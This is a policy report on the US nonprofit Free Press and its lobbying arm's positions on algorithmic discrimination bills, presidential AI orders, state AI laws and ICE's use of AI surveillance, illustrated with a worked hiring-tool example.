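# Free Press on US AI Regulation: Civil Rights Bills, Presidential Orders and State AI Laws

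## Free Press and its 2019 model law against online discrimination

Free Press is a US nonprofit that campaigns on media and internet policy. The media scholar Robert W. McChesney, the journalist John Nichols and the organiser Josh Silver founded it in 2003 to fight the concentration of media ownership. Free Press says they incorporated it on 14 August that year, when its few staff worked from an apartment in Northampton, Massachusetts. It is unrelated to The Free Press, the news outlet Bari Weiss founded.

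Free Press's first large campaign was about media ownership. In September 2003, the group and its allies got more than three million people to object after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, weakened its ownership rules. Its other signature cause became net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic on equal terms. Free Press launched the Save the Internet campaign in 2006. The FCC adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015, dismantled them under President Trump and restored them in 2024, but industry groups then blocked them in court. Free Press took up AI later than these causes, through its work on privacy and the conduct of online platforms.

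Free Press Action, whose legal name is Free Press Action Fund, is a separate organisation from Free Press. Free Press is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, while Free Press Action is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit but a charity may not, according to the League of Women Voters, a civic group that also has both kinds of organisation. That is why Free Press Action is the one that endorses bills. Its donors get no tax deduction, according to *Free Press Action Fund*, an entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings.

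Free Press, the charity, spent $8.7 million in 2025 and the Action Fund spent about $660,000, according to Free Press's audited accounts. The group says in *Financials* that neither body takes money from business, government or political parties, and that both rely on foundations and individual donors. The MacArthur Foundation gave Free Press $100,000 in 2022. This policy rules out money from the companies that the group wants Congress to regulate. Funding is still concentrated, with six donors supplying about 57% of the two bodies' contributions in 2025. Free Press's *Form 990*, its tax return for that year, lists 43 employees and $1.2 million of spending on "democracy and digital civil rights", compared with $5.3 million on journalism. The accounts list no separate AI programme.

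### Discrimination without intent

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person, such as a hiring score or a loan approval. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when such a system causes worse treatment or worse results for a legally protected group. US law recognizes two forms of discrimination. The first is intentional, as when an employer tells the software to reject women. The second is disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone meant it to.

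Software makes the second route important. A model that learns from a firm's past hiring can mark applicants down for something that correlates with race or sex, without anyone having asked for it or even knowing. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal job-discrimination law, warns that such tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether it measures what the job requires.

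A discrimination case might begin with a difference in pass rates. Suppose a hiring tool passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 36 of 100 from another. The ratio of the second group's pass rate to the first's is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, and the second group would have needed 48 passes to reach 0.8. The rule is part of the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date to 1978 according to *The Big Ten*, a commentary by the law firm Constangy. The bills that Free Press Action has drafted or backed do not use this rule as their test.

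A low ratio isn't enough to decide an employment case either, because claimants have had to show a significant statistical disparity and tie it to a specific policy. The employer could then argue that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, but the claimants could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. In the invented case, the firm might show that its tool predicts good work, and the rejected applicants might point to another tool that predicts it equally well and passes 52 of them.

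That framework is now in dispute. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026. The office objected that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so push them to take race into account. It would presume that hiring tests are job-related and impose liability only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the EEOC had sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. Rescission would not repeal the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act, and Burrows counts traditional civil-rights law among the few tools available until Congress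 writes new ones.

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also displace state rules on a whole subject. A federal floor sets a national minimum and lets states pass stricter laws, whereas a ban on state action stops them from regulating at all, even where Congress has set no rule.

### The case for a new law

Free Press Action published a model bill, the Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act, on 11 March 2019 together with the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The two groups hoped Congress would adopt it or borrow from it. Congress was then debating online privacy, and the bill treated discrimination as the main harm that a privacy law should address (Free Press Action, 2019).

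Gaurav Laroia of Free Press Action and David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee set out the evidence in Free Press Action's *Privacy Rights Are Civil Rights*. They drew on other people's investigations:

- **Jobs.** ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found employers such as Uber advertising jobs on Facebook to men only. The nonprofit Upturn found that predictive hiring tools reproduce existing inequities, especially when they learn from past hiring decisions and staff evaluations.
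- **Housing.** The Department of Housing and Urban Development was investigating Facebook over tools that let advertisers exclude people by race, gender or sexuality.
- **Credit.** Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that online mortgage lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more, and earned 11% to 17% higher profits on purchase loans to minorities.

In the case of the Uber advertisements, an advertiser chose to exclude women, which is an older, intentional kind of discrimination done with new tools. The housing case was an open investigation that had not yet produced a finding. Only the work on hiring tools and mortgages directly concerns systems that produce unequal results without anyone's instruction. Laroia and Brody also cited Home Depot, Staples and Rosetta Stone for varying their online prices by the buyer's location, but such pricing is evidence of racial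 discrimination only when combined with data on who lives where and who paid more.

The two authors argued that a new statute was needed because existing civil-rights laws have gaps online, although they considered the job and housing advertisements likely violations of those laws. Courts had not consistently applied the 1964 ban on discrimination in public accommodations (such as shops, hotels and theatres) to internet businesses. The Voting Rights Act prohibits suppressing votes by violence or intimidation but not by deception, which they called the main method on the internet. And no law made companies disclose enough about their use of personal data for an outsider to trace an unlawful result to the practice that caused it. The last point seems the strongest, because it applies even where the conduct is already illegal.

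### What the model bill prohibited

The Lawyers' Committee published the full text as *The Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act of 2019* (2019). It regulates the "processing" of personal information, a term broad enough to cover collection, analysis, sale and decision-making. The phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in it. Its central section prohibits processing personal information in a way that discriminates in offering or advertising housing, employment, credit, insurance or education. The protected characteristics include race, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation and disability, as well as two less common ones, biometric information and lawful source of income.

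This section is modelled on the Fair Housing Act and similar statutes, according to the *Section-by-Section Analysis and Explanation* (2019). It covers disparate impact as well as intent. A claimant must first prove that the processing causes a disparate impact on a protected group. The company then loses unless it shows that the processing is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest. Even if it does, the claimant can still win by showing that an alternative could serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect. The section sets no numerical threshold, so the 0.6 in the invented example would only be evidence.

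Claimants ordinarily have to identify which component of a process causes the harm, but this may be impossible from outside when a model combines hundreds of inputs. A short clause in the bill presumes that machine-learning algorithms cannot be separated into components for this purpose, unless the company proves otherwise. Rejected applicants could therefore challenge the hiring score as a whole. This is a large concession to claimants, and it conflicts directly with the position of the Office of Legal Counsel, which now wants a stricter showing that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity.

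Further provisions extend the ban on discrimination to any business that offers goods or services to the public over the internet, and prohibit the use of personal data to deceive or intimidate voters. The voting clause, unlike the others, requires intent. Larger companies would be liable for injuries caused by violations they knew of and could have stopped but did not, such as an advertiser hiding job openings from women on their platform. They would also have to audit their data practices every year for discrimination and privacy risks, report the findings publicly and have a senior officer certify the report under oath. Much of the remaining text is more familiar privacy law, which limits the use of location, health and biometric data and gives people the right to see, dispute and delete what companies hold about them.

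### Whom it covered and who could enforce it

The bill covered any person or organisation that handles more than a trivial amount of personal information in interstate commerce. It exempted governments, and contractors when they process data on a government's behalf. It also exempted information that employers process about their own workers' employment status, but not information about applicants. So it would cover the hiring tool in the example, but generally not software that picks which existing staff to dismiss. Small businesses were exempt from the audits and the duty to step in, but not from the ban on discrimination. To count as small, a business had to meet several conditions, including having no more than 50 workers and handling the data of no more than 100,000 people.

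Under the model law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, would write regulations and bring cases. State attorneys general could sue, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division could enforce the anti-discrimination provisions. Individuals could sue on their own behalf, and nonprofits on behalf of others, and companies could not force them into arbitration. A successful private claimant could receive the greater of $16,500 per violation or three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages of up to 4% of the company's annual revenue. Each affected person would count as a separate violation. If a court found that the invented tool had unlawfully processed the data of all 100 applicants in the second group, the award could reach $1.65 million under a single provision, before punitive damages.

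Companies could fairly call that severe. Laroia and Brody defended private lawsuits by pointing out that marginalised communities have often had to go to court without help from any government agency. Their argument has grown stronger since August 2026, when, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the FTC renounced discrimination cases based on disparate impact, saying they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race. If Congress had passed the model bill with the FTC as sole enforcer, the bill's disparate-impact rules might now go unused, although a statute expressly giving the agency that power would have met the objection about authority.

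### State law, and what came after

The brief preemption clause strongly favors the states, in effect making the act a federal floor with a narrow exception. The act would displace a state law only where the two were inconsistent and the FTC had decided so for that particular law. The agency could not presume that a stricter state law was inconsistent. State civil-rights and general consumer-protection laws, among others, were exempt.

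The reasoning behind it recurs in Free Press Action's later work on AI. Laroia and Brody argued that discrimination in housing or employment almost always involves the use of personal information, so a federal privacy law that broadly displaced state rules on personal information could also displace state civil-rights laws. They called preemption "a major danger to civil-rights protections nationwide" and added that some state laws are better than the federal ones.

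Bills with related provisions soon appeared in Congress. In November 2019 Representatives Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren introduced a privacy bill that would bar the use of personal data to deny opportunities to protected groups, and Free Press Action welcomed it in *The Eshoo-Lofgren Online Privacy Act Recognizes That Privacy Rights Are Civil Rights* (2019). Free Press Action (2021) later described the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act as containing "similar concepts" to the model bill, though this does not establish that the sponsors worked from the 2019 draft.

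By 2024 the group was making the argument about AI in general. In a post on AI discrimination, Free Press Action wrote that the important question is who will benefit from AI, who will control it and who will answer for the harm, not whether it is inherently good or bad. In the group's view, AI, algorithmic decisions and data gathering are all civil-rights issues, and the law has not kept up with them. This position is not hostile to AI itself, but it does not settle how to judge a tool that serves most people well and one group badly. The 2019 test of necessity and alternatives gives more guidance on that case.

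The post also went further than the 2019 model bill. It endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act and called for checks on AI tools before they go on the market, whereas the model bill had relied on yearly audits of practices already in use. The post named decisions by courts, police and immigration officials among those that worried the group, although the model bill had exempted government.

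## Two federal bills on algorithmic discrimination

Free Press Action has endorsed two bills that use ideas from its 2019 model bill. The Platform Transparency Act regulates social networks and other online platforms, while the AI Civil Rights Act covers automated decisions by almost any business, from hiring to insurance. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has introduced each twice, and neither has left committee.

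### What the Platform Transparency Act prohibits

Markey and Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, introduced the first version in May 2021 and the second in July 2023. The second, the *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (2023), applies to commercial websites and apps that give users a forum for their own content, such as Facebook. It would normally not cover a bank's lending model or a hiring score that an employer uses on its own applicants.

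The bill would bar platforms from processing personal information in a way that discriminates in advertising or offering housing, employment, credit, insurance, healthcare or education. It would also bar them from using it to segregate people or deny them the services of a public accommodation, which the bill defines to include any business that sells to the public over the internet. This would close the gap in the 1964 Civil Rights Act that Free Press Action complained about in 2019. The bill would also ban intentionally deceiving or intimidating voters.

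The bans do not mention age, although Next TV's *Bill Banning Algorithmic Discrimination Reintroduced* quotes a summary from Markey's office that does. They also omit immigration status, which Free Press Action listed in its description of the 2021 version.

Suppose a landlord pays a social network to advertise an apartment and uses its targeting tools to exclude Black users or parents. The landlord would already be violating the Fair Housing Act, so the main change is that the network would also be liable for carrying out the instruction.

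Now suppose the landlord excludes nobody, but the network's software has learned who tends to click on such advertisements. It shows this one to 3,000 of the city's 5,000 white users and 1,200 of its 5,000 Black users, or 60% against 24%. A separate rule prohibits algorithms that are not "safe and effective". An algorithm with unequal outcomes is safe only if a compelling, non-discriminatory interest justifies them and no less discriminatory means would serve that interest. Getting more clicks would probably not qualify. The 2019 model bill was less strict on this point and required only a "substantial, legitimate" interest.

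However, the people who missed the advertisement could not sue under the safety rule, because individuals may sue only under the bans on discrimination and voter deception. The bill leaves courts to decide whether those bans cover unintended disparities. If the bans do, a court could award a successful claimant the greater of $2,500 or actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all enforce the safety rule. Since the FTC has renounced disparate-impact cases, the states seem most likely to enforce it. A state would have to notify the FTC, and could not sue a company while the FTC was suing it over the same violation.

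Platforms would also keep whatever protection they have under section 230 of the Communications Act, which shields them from liability for what users post. A network could argue that the landlord wrote the advertisement and chose its audience. That defence looks weaker in the second case, where the network's own software determined who saw the advertisement.

### What platforms would have to disclose

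The network would have to tell users, in plain language, what personal information its algorithms use, how it collects that information and how it ranks the different kinds when promoting or withholding content. The FTC would write rules on which types of algorithm need this notice. The agency would also have two years to write rules against unfair or deceptive advertising practices.

The apartment advertisement would go into a public, searchable library and stay there for two years after it ran. Anyone could look up the landlord's name, the cost, the dates and the targeting criteria. The library would show who received the advertisement only if the network had given the landlord that information. In the second case, where the landlord chose no discriminatory criteria, the entry might show no sign of discrimination.

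The better evidence would be in a record that the network must keep for five years and give to the FTC on request. The record describes the data used to develop the algorithm and how the company tested it for bias. For algorithms that affect housing, jobs and similar opportunities, the record must also include an assessment of whether outcomes differ by race, sex and other characteristics. Small businesses are exempt from that assessment. The public would not see the record, so an outside group would still depend on the FTC to examine it.

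Platforms other than small businesses would publish a report on content moderation at least once a year. It would count their decisions by policy and by whether software or people made them, and state how many they reversed on appeal and how many followed a government request. It would also give aggregate demographic information about the users whose posts they moderated, though platforms would not have to collect new personal data for this. A senior officer would certify the public disclosures under oath.

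These moderation reports are vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting moderation, the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges the posts in a feed. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law. The laws also required platforms to explain individual moderation decisions to the users affected, which is a different duty from producing moderation reports. The Court told the lower courts to consider whether that requirement unduly burdened expression.

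Two months later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. The law required platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced companies to state opinions on contested subjects. In 2025, California agreed not to enforce those provisions.

The Platform Transparency Act is easier to defend than the California law because it names no such categories. A platform would report numbers under its own policies, and a count of reversed decisions is a fact rather than an opinion. The requirement to give a "complete description" of moderation practices and the FTC's power to add items to the report are riskier. Carmen Scurato, then senior policy counsel at Free Press Action, said in 2021 that platforms were already transparent to a degree and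 that the bill would require more. Her point helps answer the complaint that reporting is a burden, but not the objection that the government is compelling speech.

The bill would also set up a task force of 13 federal bodies, led by the FTC and the Justice Department. Its study would include matters the bans barely touch, such as worker monitoring and the software universities use to watch students during exams. The first report would be due 180 days after enactment, with another every two years.

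### Why Free Press Action backed it

Free Press Action was one of 13 endorsers that Senator Markey's office (2021) listed when the bill first appeared. In her statement, Scurato called its transparency requirements "a necessary step" towards holding platforms accountable for practices that produce unequal outcomes for Black and brown people. Public Knowledge, an allied advocacy group, instead praised the provisions that let individuals sue and require companies to check that their algorithms work as intended.

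In a June 2021 interview, Hendrix's *Evaluating the Algorithmic Justice & Online Transparency Act* (2021), Scurato said Free Press Action had talked to Markey about what was happening on the platforms. She liked that the bill did much of what a privacy law should do without explicitly being one. She pointed to the many cases in which housing and job advertising had discriminated against people of color. She also thought the FTC would need more resources because it would have to write rules and run a task force. The 2023 text funds the task force with "such sums as are necessary" but provides no extra money for the rest of the FTC's work.

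Free Press Action's petition *Tell Congress to Stop Lethal Misinformation and Algorithmic Discrimination* went much further, citing a July 2021 surgeon general's advisory on health misinformation and telling supporters that the bill "would stop lethal misinformation from spreading on social media". The 2023 text would not do that. It prohibits certain lies about voting, and the reports it requires might show how a platform handles false health claims, but the platform could still recommend those claims.

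Nora Benavidez, the group's senior counsel, gave a more modest account to a Canadian parliamentary committee on 7 December 2023. The official transcript, the House of Commons of Canada's *CHPC Committee Meeting* (2023), is dated 5 December because the committee suspended the meeting that day and resumed it two days later. According to openparliament.ca, she told the committee that Free Press Action endorsed Markey's bill and had met him the day before. She called for "a first step of understanding" what companies do with their business models and moderation, and said companies often give way when threatened with regulation.

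Her opening statement, in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #103 for Canadian Heritage in the 44th Parliament*, contains a better argument for compulsory disclosure than the petition does. She said that Facebook had cut off New York University's Ad Observatory in 2021 after months of research into its advertising library, and that Twitter had priced most researchers out of its data. A company that discloses voluntarily can stop when the results embarrass it. The Platform Transparency Act would make its library a legal requirement and open it to anyone without an account.

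By then the 2023 version had already stalled. LegiScan's *US HB4624* (2023) lists the House bill's last action as its referral to a subcommittee on 14 July, the day after its introduction. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, as the 2021 version had two years earlier.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024 and again on 2 December 2025, when Representative Yvette Clarke of New York led the House version. The U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), the current Senate bill (S. 3308), applies to "consequential actions", meaning acts likely to materially affect a person's access to things such as work, education, housing, utilities, healthcare, credit or insurance, or the terms on which they get them. The bill covers software even if it only helps a human decide, so an employer could not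 avoid the bill by having a recruiter approve each score.

The list also includes policing, sentencing, immigration, elections and government benefits, but the duties only partly apply to government. A "developer" includes a company that builds a tool for a public agency. A "deployer" is someone who uses a tool for a commercial act, and police departments do not ordinarily engage in commercial acts. The vendor of a predictive-policing system would need an audit, but the department using it apparently would not. The deployer duties may therefore not cover many of the decisions by courts, police and immigration officials that Free Press Action had named as a concern.

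The test for disparate impact closely follows the 2019 model bill, including the presumption that claimants can challenge the software as a whole. In the earlier hiring example, the employer and the vendor would both have to justify the tool. Even if they did, they would lose if the rival tool could meet the same need with a smaller disparity.

Most of the bill is meant to find the problem before anyone applies for the job. The vendor and the employer would each first evaluate whether the tool could plausibly cause harm. If so, each would hire an independent auditor. The vendor's auditor would examine the training data, testing across demographic groups and possible alternatives. The employer's auditor would examine how the employer plans to use the tool, what it replaces and whether its use is proportionate. Both companies would then have to consult affected communities, take reasonable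 measures against any harm identified, and certify that harm or disparate impact is unlikely.

The employer would check the tool again every year and need an outside audit if it found that the tool had caused harm. It would send a summary to the vendor, which would have to review the summaries from all its customers. A disparity that looks like chance at one small firm may be obvious across 50 of them. Full evaluations would go to the FTC within 30 days and summaries to the public, with trade secrets removed.

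The preliminary evaluation is the weak point, because the company itself decides whether harm is plausible. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, in *AI Civil Rights Act*, argues that companies' internal checks are not enough, yet an internal check determines whether the independent one happens. A company that finds no plausible harm must send its finding and an explanation to the FTC, but this helps only if FTC staff read them. The bill would let the FTC hire up to 500 more people for this work, which partly addresses the concern Scurato raised in 2021.

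The right to human review is less definite than the rest. The FTC would have two years to write rules on when people may opt out of an automated decision and when they may appeal to a human. It could consider feasibility, and a reluctant commission could make both rights narrow. The bill would require a study of whether a right to an explanation is feasible, but it would not create that right.

### How the bills compare

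| | Platform Transparency Act (2023) | AI Civil Rights Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Commercial platforms with user-generated content | Developers and commercial users of software for consequential decisions |
| When bias checks happen | No fixed time; results go into a record for the FTC | Before use, before material changes, and every year |
| Outside audit | None | Where the company finds harm plausible, or finds that harm occurred |
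| Small businesses | Exempt from the bias assessment, moderation reports and advertisement library | No general exemption |
| Private lawsuits | For discrimination or voter deception | For a breach of any main duty, including audits and notices |
| Private award | $2,500 or actual damages, whichever is greater | $15,000 per violation or triple damages, whichever is greater |
| State law | No clause displacing it | Expressly preserves other state and local duties |

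The bills' remedies differ greatly. In the hiring example, the tool rejected 64 applicants from the second group. If a court counted each rejection as one violation, the AI Civil Rights Act would allow $960,000 before punitive damages. A state attorney general could seek civil penalties of $15,000 per violation or 4% of the company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater. Neither bill would let companies force claimants into arbitration.

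*US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch* (Whitford, 2025) describes the AI Civil Rights Act as a floor for states to build on. The act's text supports that reading, since a company that complied with it would still have to meet any stricter state duty.

The obvious objection to the audits is their cost. A vendor that sells its hiring tool to 200 employers could trigger 201 audits, one for itself and one for each customer, and a firm with ten employees would need the same evaluation as a multinational. The vendor must share its report on request, but each customer still needs its own because the same tool can treat applicants fairly at one cut-off score and unfairly at another. It is harder to see why a small firm that uses the tool exactly as the vendor tested it should pay for a second full audit.

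In response to the general complaint about innovation, the Lawyers' Committee argues that civil-rights laws made the housing and job markets fairer without destroying them. It also argues that lawsuits alone come too late, because people often don't know that software harmed them. The second is a good argument for testing software in advance, but neither addresses the cost to small firms.

The deeper dispute is over disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel objects on constitutional grounds that such liability pushes employers to take race into account, so a new statute would not remove the objection. Supporters can answer that the AI Civil Rights Act does not require equal results, because a company may keep a disparity that it can justify and cannot reduce by other means. The Supreme Court also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but warned against applying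 them in ways that lead to quotas.

The drafting makes that answer less secure. The certification covers "harm" as well as disparate impact, and the definition of harm includes adverse effects based on a protected characteristic, with no exception for justified ones. A cautious employer might conclude that it could defend a disparity in court but not certify the tool, and might adjust scores by race to be safe. Extending the justification test to the certification would remove much of the pressure to do so.

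### Endorsements and prospects

A representative of Free Press Action joined Markey for the bill's introduction on 24 September 2024. In a post, the group argued that the public had had no input or recourse when hidden systems caused harm, and welcomed the duty to audit AI tools and publish the results. It was part of a coalition that grew to 80 experts and organisations that November, when Markey announced 54 more endorsements, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Senator Markey Celebrates 54 New Endorsements of His Comprehensive AI Civil Rights* (2024). Free Press Action endorsed the bill again in 2025, welcoming its reintroduction in a statement published by Markey's office.

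The support has not extended to Republicans in Congress. The 2024 version died in committee, according to Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill*. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) lists five Senate sponsors, all Democrats, and no action since the bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The House version was also still in committee in September 2026. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

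## Responses to Biden's and Trump's federal AI policies

With Markey's bills stuck in committee, federal AI policy since 2023 has come mainly from presidents. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and has since issued his own rules. Free Press has published little about either president's rules, but a good deal about the government's use of AI to watch people.

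### Biden's order and its limits

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), lists discrimination and bias among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse. Biden addressed these harms mostly by assigning tasks to federal agencies. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had to explain how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening software and targeted housing advertisements. The Labor Department had to write guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. The health and agriculture departments had to advise states on automated systems in benefit programmes, including how people could appeal to a human. The attorney general had to study AI in policing, bail, sentencing and prisons, and recommend best practices.

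A president can direct the executive branch and use powers that Congress has delegated, but cannot create new duties for private companies in general. Guidance on the Fair Housing Act, for example, explains how the department interprets a law that landlords must already follow. In the earlier hiring example, an employer with federal contracts would have learned what officials expected of it, while other employers would have been subject only to existing law.

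The order did bind some companies, through the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute. According to *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024), large AI developers and cloud providers had to share safety-test information with the government. That duty concerned national security and public safety, so a company selling hiring scores would not have had to report anything about bias. Biden himself said in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023) that "we still need Congress to act".

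The order had more force inside the government. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, issued memo M-24-10. It covered AI used as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, which was presumed to include many uses in policing, immigration, hiring and benefits. Agencies had until December 2024 to adopt safeguards for this AI or stop using it, although their chief AI officers could grant waivers. National security systems were exempt.

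If a federal agency had used the invented hiring tool, with its pass rates of 60% and 36%, M-24-10 would have required it to look for that gap and reduce it if it amounted to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. The agency would also have had to notify the people it rejected and, where practicable, let them opt out of the software or ask a human to reconsider.

Free Press appears to have issued no statement of its own on Biden's order. A month before the order, its lobbying arm, Free Press Action, had set out its policy goals in *How Tech Companies & Policymakers Can Fight AI Harms* (2023). The guide called on Congress to ban algorithms that profile users in ways that discriminate by age, race or sex in employment, housing, lending and online commerce. It also called for the FTC to write and enforce rules against data abuses, and for several departments, including Justice and Labor, to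 study the use of personal information in their fields and report regularly to Congress on discriminatory effects.

Biden's instructions to the attorney general came close to one of those studies. The ban needed a statute. Because the FTC was an independent agency, Biden only encouraged it to consider new rules. The order also could not impose the guide's limit on how much data companies collect. Free Press Action justified that limit by arguing that neither companies nor governments can misuse data that nobody has collected. This argument became more important to the group under Trump.

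Other groups did respond to the order, and some found it weak on policing. Wilkins (2023) quotes Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, who saw a "gaping hole" where the order should have limited law enforcement's use of AI. M-24-10 later set some of these limits for federal agencies, but it did not regulate state and local police.

### What Trump changed

The Trump administration objected that Biden's order burdened the companies building AI. Trump replaced it with Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, in which he promised to remove barriers to innovation and made American "dominance" in AI the goal of policy. He also called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order led to an AI Action Plan that July, which Tech Brew (2025) summed up as hostile to regulation, to "woke AI" and to states that regulate AI.

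The rules for agencies' own use of AI changed less than the revocation suggests. In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which it presented as a way to cut bureaucracy so that agencies could adopt AI faster. The new memo puts tools that affect rights or safety in a single "high-impact" category. It still requires testing before use, impact assessments, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, and it gave agencies a year to comply.

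However, M-25-21 drops the separate duties to check for disparities between demographic groups, notify people of adverse decisions and offer an opt-out. An agency using the hypothetical hiring tool would still have to consider civil rights in its assessment and might well discover the gap between 60 and 36, but it would no longer be specifically required to look for one. A rejected applicant might not know there was anything to appeal.

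Trump issued his order against "woke AI" with the action plan on 23 July 2025. According to Cooper, Klapper and colleagues in *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*, it directs agencies to buy large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, only if they are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The administration reasoned that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but should not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

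The best-known example was a Google image generator that, in February 2024, depicted America's founding fathers as Black, Asian and Native American men. Google quickly fixed it, according to Fortune (2025). Built In's *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Is Here, And It’s About What You’d Expect* quotes Trump as saying at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

This bias differs from the kind Free Press Action wants Congress to address. The image generator got history wrong, and a more accurate picture would have fixed the problem. But a hiring score can accurately predict past managers' choices and still reject one group far more often. Since the order covers only language models, it does not stop an agency from testing a hiring score for disparities. It could still discourage some useful corrections, because it lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among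 the ideological concepts that should be kept out of models. A vendor whose chatbot gave worse career advice to Black users might worry about how officials would view a fix.

Free Press' *2025 Fall Update* (2025), the group's long account of its year, does not mention the revocation, M-25-21 or the purchasing order. Its section on AI covers data centres, the AI Civil Rights Act and the moratorium on state laws. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) includes responses to the July plan from many organisations, but none from Free Press.

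The update does record that in May 2025 Free Press urged the FTC to respect platforms' First Amendment right to set their own moderation policies. Its advocacy director, Jenna Ruddock, called government intervention in those decisions "unwise and unlawful". The same reasoning would count against federal pressure on what chatbots tell the public, but it is harder to apply to purchasing, where the government is a customer. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital-rights group, accepted that the government may choose what it buys, but argued that it may not use that power to punish companies for the ideas their models convey to everyone else.

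### Aaron's statement, checked against the reporting

In December 2025, Free Press Action criticised the administration's own use of AI more directly in a statement welcoming the reintroduction of the AI Civil Rights Act. The statement, by Craig Aaron, the group's president and co-CEO, appears in *Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, from the senator's office.

Aaron said that protecting people's rights was becoming more urgent as AI spread into every part of life. He said AI increasingly determines access to education, jobs, healthcare, housing, insurance and other economic opportunities, and affects how people fare with courts, police and immigration officials. He said "shadowy federal forces and local law enforcement" were adopting commercial tools and using them to watch protests, "silence dissent" and check loyalty to an administration he called "increasingly authoritarian".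 He added that such systems can reproduce real-world biases and "routinely cause harm". He called the bill "a serious step" that would help policymakers keep up with the technology instead of worsening its discriminatory effects.

The evidence that the federal government uses commercial AI tools is strongest in immigration enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists ELITE, a tool made by the data-analysis company Palantir, in its AI inventory, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. According to the inventory, ELITE helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers extract addresses from records and build leads. The news site 404 Media, which obtained the user guide, reported that ELITE maps potential deportation targets and gives each address a "confidence score". Federal spending on AI tools for tracking immigrants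 has reached record levels under Trump, according to a report covered by Mansoor (2026) in *‘We should be worried’*.

The claim about protests is also well supported. The University of Michigan's June 2026 policy brief, *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, describes a system that combines government databases with licence-plate cameras to follow immigrants and their allies. According to the brief, ICE also uses the company Penlink to gather information on social media users, and it locates protesters' phones without a warrant. Reader Supported News' *The Powerful Tools in ICE’s Arsenal to Track Suspects — and Protesters* reports that ICE leaders have claimed authority to use every available tool against networks of anti-ICE protesters, including US citizens.

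It is harder to show that the tools "silence dissent", because that depends on what people decide not to say. Reader Supported News' *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon* reports that ICE has asked contractors how they could help it monitor social media, with about 12 contractors in Vermont and 16 staff in California. In the article, David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned of a "massive chilling effect". His warning is a reasonable fear about a plan, not a measure of how many people have stopped speaking or protesting.

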